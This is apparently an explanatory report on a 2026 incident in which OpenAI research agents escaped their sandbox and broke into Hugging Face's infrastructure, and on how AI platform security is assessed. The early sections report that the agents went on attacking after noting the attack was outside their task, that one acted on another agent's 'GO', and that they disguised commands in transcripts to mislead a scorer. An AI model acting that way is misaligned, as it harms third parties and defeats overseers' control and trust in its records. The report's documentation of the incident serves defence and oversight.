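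The agents had gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so a more serious danger for users was that they might have altered software or models that many people download. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected hashes, and they matched. This is good evidence that nobody had replaced those files, as long as the intruders could not also change the expected hashes. The comparison would not detect malicious code added to the source before an official build, so Hugging Face also had to review the code.

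That review found no unauthorised changes, according to noze. OpenAI reports that an agent did modify a private repository and propose the change for inclusion, which set off an automated job, but that the change never reached production. Hugging Face's finding may refer to what remained after the proposed change was deleted.

The hash checks covered Hugging Face's own software. The company reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that users publish on the hub. A user could confirm this independently only for files whose publisher had signed them or kept a separate list of hashes.

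### What the companies changed

Hugging Face stopped its servers from running code in datasets, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also blocked programs in its clusters from reaching the cloud service that issues machine credentials, which noze says they had been able to reach.

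OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment, put the agents' code in virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It withdrew the research model and locked away its weights. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of the largest training runs were still on hold after the pause. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and tests. Responders to a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders understood what was happening but let it continue.

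OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The agents had first regained internet access more than three days before the breach, so OpenAI seems to date the escape from a later step. The test also favoured the new monitoring, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident.

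The separation failed again on 20 September, despite two months of work on it, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. This time OpenAI noticed quickly. Its monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

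OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

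### What outsiders have checked

Some of the evidence is independent of the companies' accounts. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is based on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories.

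Wijk and colleagues had the best access. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report or its plans for improvement.

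The records may not be completely accurate either. Agents had tried to disguise their actions because they thought the scoring program would read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts examined. These changes were all small, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

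Several important claims therefore rest on the companies' own accounts. Only OpenAI has described the warnings in May, the decision on 27 June and the replay of its new monitoring. The finding that published packages were clean comes from Hugging Face, which worked with outside forensic specialists. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

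### A new kind of incident or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, also called it a major warning shot in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some continued after noting that the attack was probably outside their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

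Noze argues that the intrusion became serious because of an account with too many rights, a badly stored signing key and a network key left within reach, and that the main lesson has little to do with AI. The training organisation SANS similarly says that the investigation used techniques the field has taught for twenty years. Hugging Face's timeline ends with the remark that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

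Noze's argument is convincing for what happened inside Hugging Face. Fixing the shared account and keeping production credentials off the servers that open strangers' datasets would have greatly limited a human intruder too. The argument is less convincing for OpenAI, where agents repeatedly found unknown flaws in a program meant to contain them. Patching cannot remove a flaw nobody knows about, although better separation can limit what an attacker gains from it. OpenAI also had to defend against the agents it was testing, which most companies' threat models would not have included.

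The practical disagreement is about whether better security would be enough. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September escape supports this view, since it followed a major effort to strengthen the barriers. It also shows that fast monitoring can prevent a breach after a barrier fails, at least when the model doesn't try hard to hide. SANS warns that the July agents were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and that a human attacker would tell them to be.

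## Judging the security of a whole platform

Hugging Face had many security controls in July 2026, but one shared account with too many rights helped the intruding agents take control of large parts of its infrastructure. Because one weakness can make the other controls useless, a list of sound individual controls is not enough to judge a platform. Assessors try to judge the whole platform using checklists, scores, penetration tests, certificates and assurance cases.

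### Checklists

A control checklist names the measures a platform should have, and an assessor marks those in place. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* introduces a free catalogue of more than 200 pages from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has its own list of controls, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) explains how companies that supply AI platforms to other businesses can implement each one.

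OWASP's catalogue deliberately covers only threats to AI-specific assets, such as weights and training data, and leaves other threats to an organisation's ordinary security programme. A platform that relied only on this catalogue could satisfy every item and still have an account like the one at Hugging Face.

The lists also share authors. The OWASP AI Exchange reports that it contributed 70 pages to the standard ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 pages to the standards for the EU AI Act, and its founder works on both. Because of this overlap, agreement among these documents is weak evidence that they are right, as with the frameworks of 2023.

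### How a score works

A platform with 48 of 50 controls may lack the two that would stop an attacker. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, October 2026) addresses this with rules that a computer can run.

An assessor first gives each control a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on files that others can inspect. The program then combines the controls into defences:

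strength of a defence = the lower of (weakest required control, strongest alternative control).

For each attack technique, some defences are core and others optional. A technique's feasibility is 3, the worst level, if any core defence has a strength of 0. Its feasibility is 0 only if every core defence has a strength of 3 and every optional defence has a strength of at least 2.

KServe, the model-serving platform, scored 3 for fixing the versions of its software packages, 1 for publishing hashes of its releases and 0 for a software bill of materials. If a core defence required all three, its strength would be 0, and the attack it should stop would get a feasibility of 3, however good the other controls were.

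The total covers 54 techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI:

total = Σ (feasibility × impact).

The platform's owner is supposed to set the impact of each attack, but Huang and colleagues set it to 2 throughout their experiments, so the worst possible total is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They scored five open-source projects, then recalculated the totals as if each had raised up to eight controls to the top level. They also tried a permissive version of the rules, in which any one control is enough for a defence, and a strict version that requires all of them.

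| Project | Normal rules, before and after | Permissive rules, before and after | Strict rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198, 184 | 192, 172 | 324, 324 |
| vLLM | 232, 210 | 230, 200 | 324, 324 |
| Ultralytics | 298, 256 | 284, 238 | 324, 324 |
| TorchServe | 268, 230 | 260, 216 | 324, 324 |
| Cassava example | 324, 266 | 324, 248 | 324, 324 |

For KServe, switching from normal to strict rules added 126 points, while strengthening the controls removed only 14. A total therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which rules produced it. Huang and colleagues recommend publishing the exact version of the rules with every result, which at least lets others repeat the calculation.

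The totals also depend on what the assessor can see. Only 15 of the framework's 62 controls leave evidence in public code, and a missing file counts as 0. A company that keeps its incident plan private would score as if it had none. The cassava project got the worst possible total, but it is only a small demonstration of how to deploy a model that classifies leaves.

### Whether scores predict resistance to attack

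Two assessors, working separately, scored KServe and vLLM and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases. Huang and colleagues consider this good enough, since all but one of the disagreements were by a single level. However, in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. These disagreements matter most because the rules treat a missing core defence as the worst case. On KServe alone, the assessors agreed on only seven of 15 controls.

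The team used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check that the rules always give an answer and that strengthening a control never raises an attack's feasibility. All 302 checks passed. They prove that the scoring is consistent, but the rules could still be wrong about what attackers can do.

Huang and colleagues did not attack any of the projects, and they say their feasibility levels are not probabilities or forecasts. Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025), in *AI Security Assurance*, propose a broader framework that combines requirements, tests and audits into an assurance level from basic to high. They call it conceptual and have not yet validated it in practice. Neither study provides evidence that a platform with a better score is harder to break into.

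Researchers could test whether scores match how hard platforms are to attack by scoring, say, 20 platforms and having the same team attack each one with the same time and budget. With so few platforms, a rank correlation below about 0.45 between the scores and the attackers' difficulty could easily be due to chance. Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would volunteer. Until somebody runs one, a score is most useful for tracking one platform over time under fixed rules, and should not be used to decide which of two platforms is safer.

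### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, specialists attack the platform with its owner's permission and try to reach an agreed goal, such as copying a file from the system that stores an AI model's weights. If the company uses a decoy as large as the real weights file, the test also covers its limits on outgoing data. The company can measure how long its staff take to notice the attack, as the American red-team exercises of 2026 did.

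A successful test attack is strong evidence that a platform is insecure, since it shows a complete path through the controls, including weaknesses that no single item on a checklist would reveal. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the platform is secure. Even if five independent teams all fail, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers may also have more time than the testers, and they can bribe employees or steal equipment, which test rules usually forbid.

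Test results also go out of date, because a misconfigured network service, like the one behind OpenAI's September 2026 escape, can appear the day after a test. A platform therefore needs a new test after large changes.

### An assurance case for the served weights

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a particular claim, with evidence for each step. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) described such cases as a way to explain why people can trust a safety-critical system for its intended use. OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in November 2026, when *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced "safety cases" for the company's models.

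Suppose a company wants to show that every server answering its customers uses the weights it approved on 1 December. Its case could have four steps:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The company approved a particular set of files | Two employees' signatures on a manifest of the files' hashes | Nobody has stolen the signing keys |
| The loading program accepts only those files | Its source code, and a test in which it refused an altered file | There is no other way to load weights |
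| Every server runs that program | A remote attestation from each server | Nobody has extracted an attestation key |
| The weights stay the same after loading | A review of the measured software, which runs in protected memory | The protected environment has no exploitable flaw |

All four steps have to hold. An assessor who is 95% sure of each step may be only 80% sure of the claim, because the four 5% doubts could add up to 20%. Extra steps therefore weaken an argument, unlike extra independent layers of defence, which make a platform harder to attack.

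This case is most likely to fail at the assumption in its third step. With an attack like TEE.fail, the owner of the machines could load different weights on an unprotected server and forge its attestation. The evidence for the second and fourth steps would still look sound, but it would describe software that the server was not running.

The company can reduce this risk with evidence that does not depend on the hardware. For example, an auditor could check a random sample of replies against a trusted copy of the approved model, using the same random seeds. The auditor also needs the network's routing records, because the company might have left a server off its list.

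ETSI's 2026 requirements for AI computing platforms recommend checking a model before use but do not require it, so a platform can meet them without being able to make this case. They require access controls on logs but only recommend preventing changes to recorded entries. An auditor might therefore find no reliable record of which files the servers loaded.

The company writes its own case and chooses the evidence, so a well-written case can still be misleading. Unlike a score, though, a case states specific assumptions that critics can challenge. This case also has a narrow scope, so the approved weights could contain a backdoor even if the case is sound.

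### Standards and laws in late 2026

The most direct set of requirements is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which applies to AI models and systems in general. It grew out of the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the UK government released in January and submitted to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a first version in April, with 13 principles divided into 72 smaller ones, and the full European standard in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but their adoption does not oblige companies to follow it.

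Among other things, ETSI requires developers to keep an inventory of their assets, separate their development environments, and publish hashes of the model components they release. Anyone who plans to use a released model must repeat its evaluations. Organisations must also log what users and systems do and carry out security testing. ETSI recommends, but does not require, analysing the logs for signs of an attack and using independent testers.

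Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. An assessor can immediately see whether a developer has published hashes, but deciding whether a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is far harder, because the answer depends on the attacks and on the tester's skill. In a talk on radio equipment, ETSI (2021) said that legal certainty required tests with a clear pass or fail and no human judgement. That would rule out most penetration tests, although they provide some of the best evidence about a whole platform.

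Certification means that an independent body checks a product or organisation against published requirements, using an agreed method. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing such a method for its AI standard. ETSI already has both a baseline standard for consumer devices and a method for assessing products against it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, that baseline is meant to stop elementary attacks, such as guessing a password. A similar certificate for an AI platform would be useful to its customers, but it would not show that the platform could resist an attack by a capable state.

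In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. NIST planned to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project was renamed because a September executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". One planned overlay is for AI developers, and the project as a whole covers components such as weights and training data. Organisations will be free to choose which suggestions they adopt.

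ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, came out in October 2026. It explains how attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems, how to detect such attacks and what to do about them. It is guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a platform against it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned data or tampered models. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces it.

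According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the delay was meant to allow the necessary standards to be ready first. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately deals with a vulnerability, which would help with the problem of subjective tests.

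| Document | Status in late 2026 | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's AI security standard | Published, voluntary | The company, or a customer who asks for evidence |
| UK government's code | Published, voluntary | The company |
| NIST's overlays | No public draft by 20 October | Nobody yet |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published as guidance | Nobody, since it sets no requirements |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider, under the supervision of national authorities |
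| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | European Commission |

The Act places duties on providers of AI systems and models, so a company that only rents out servers may have none under these articles. Its customers will still need evidence about the servers to meet their own duties, and they may start to ask for it in contracts.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

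The leading AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

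OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a few redactions can remove much of the evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

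These four organisations mainly study models, and a favourable report on a model's behaviour is weak evidence that the platform holding it is secure. A behavioural assessment might test whether a model deceives its users or tries to escape its test environment, while a security assessment checks whether someone could steal or replace the weights, read customers' data or delete the logs. A model can behave well even when an attacker has stolen the administrator password for its server.

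The two overlap when the model itself is the attacker, as in July 2026. An assessor then has to know both what the model might attempt and what the barriers would stop. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report came close to such an assessment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. After seeing non-public examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

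Neither announcement is an independent audit of how well a company protects its weights. Such an audit would be harder to publish because a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Some redaction is therefore reasonable, but the assessor could still publish the scope, the length of the test, the type of attacker it simulated and whether that attacker reached its goal. It could release the details once the company had fixed the flaws.

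### Whether compliance replaces security

Critics of security standards argue that companies focus on satisfying the assessor, writing the required documents and passing the inspection but neglecting threats that the standards do not list. Dimitri van Zantvliet, head of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praises the OWASP AI Exchange for dealing with real threats "without burdening engineers with irrelevant checklists."

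Huang and colleagues raised the vulnerability scanning score of their own copy of KServe from 0 to 3, the maximum, just by adding a file that runs an automatic code scan. Their assessment looked for evidence of the scan in the project's files, so a developer who routinely overrode the scan's warnings might keep the full score. But adding the scan and a bill of materials lowered the feasibility of only one attack technique out of 54, which suggests that the overall result is harder to inflate than a single score.

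The main defence of checklists is that many successful attacks exploit failures that a basic checklist covers, such as the Hugging Face tokens exposed in 2023 and the overprivileged account of 2026. The high signing rate on Maven Central suggests that rules can also change what developers do, but it doesn't show that the signing rule prevented attacks.

The reply is stronger for basic measures than for defence against capable attackers, who will look for whatever the rules leave out. The objection is strongest where a company can comply by producing a document. For example, a company can easily satisfy a rule that requires a policy on verifying models without verifying any. If the assessor swaps in an altered model file and checks whether the service still starts, the company can pass only if its verification works.
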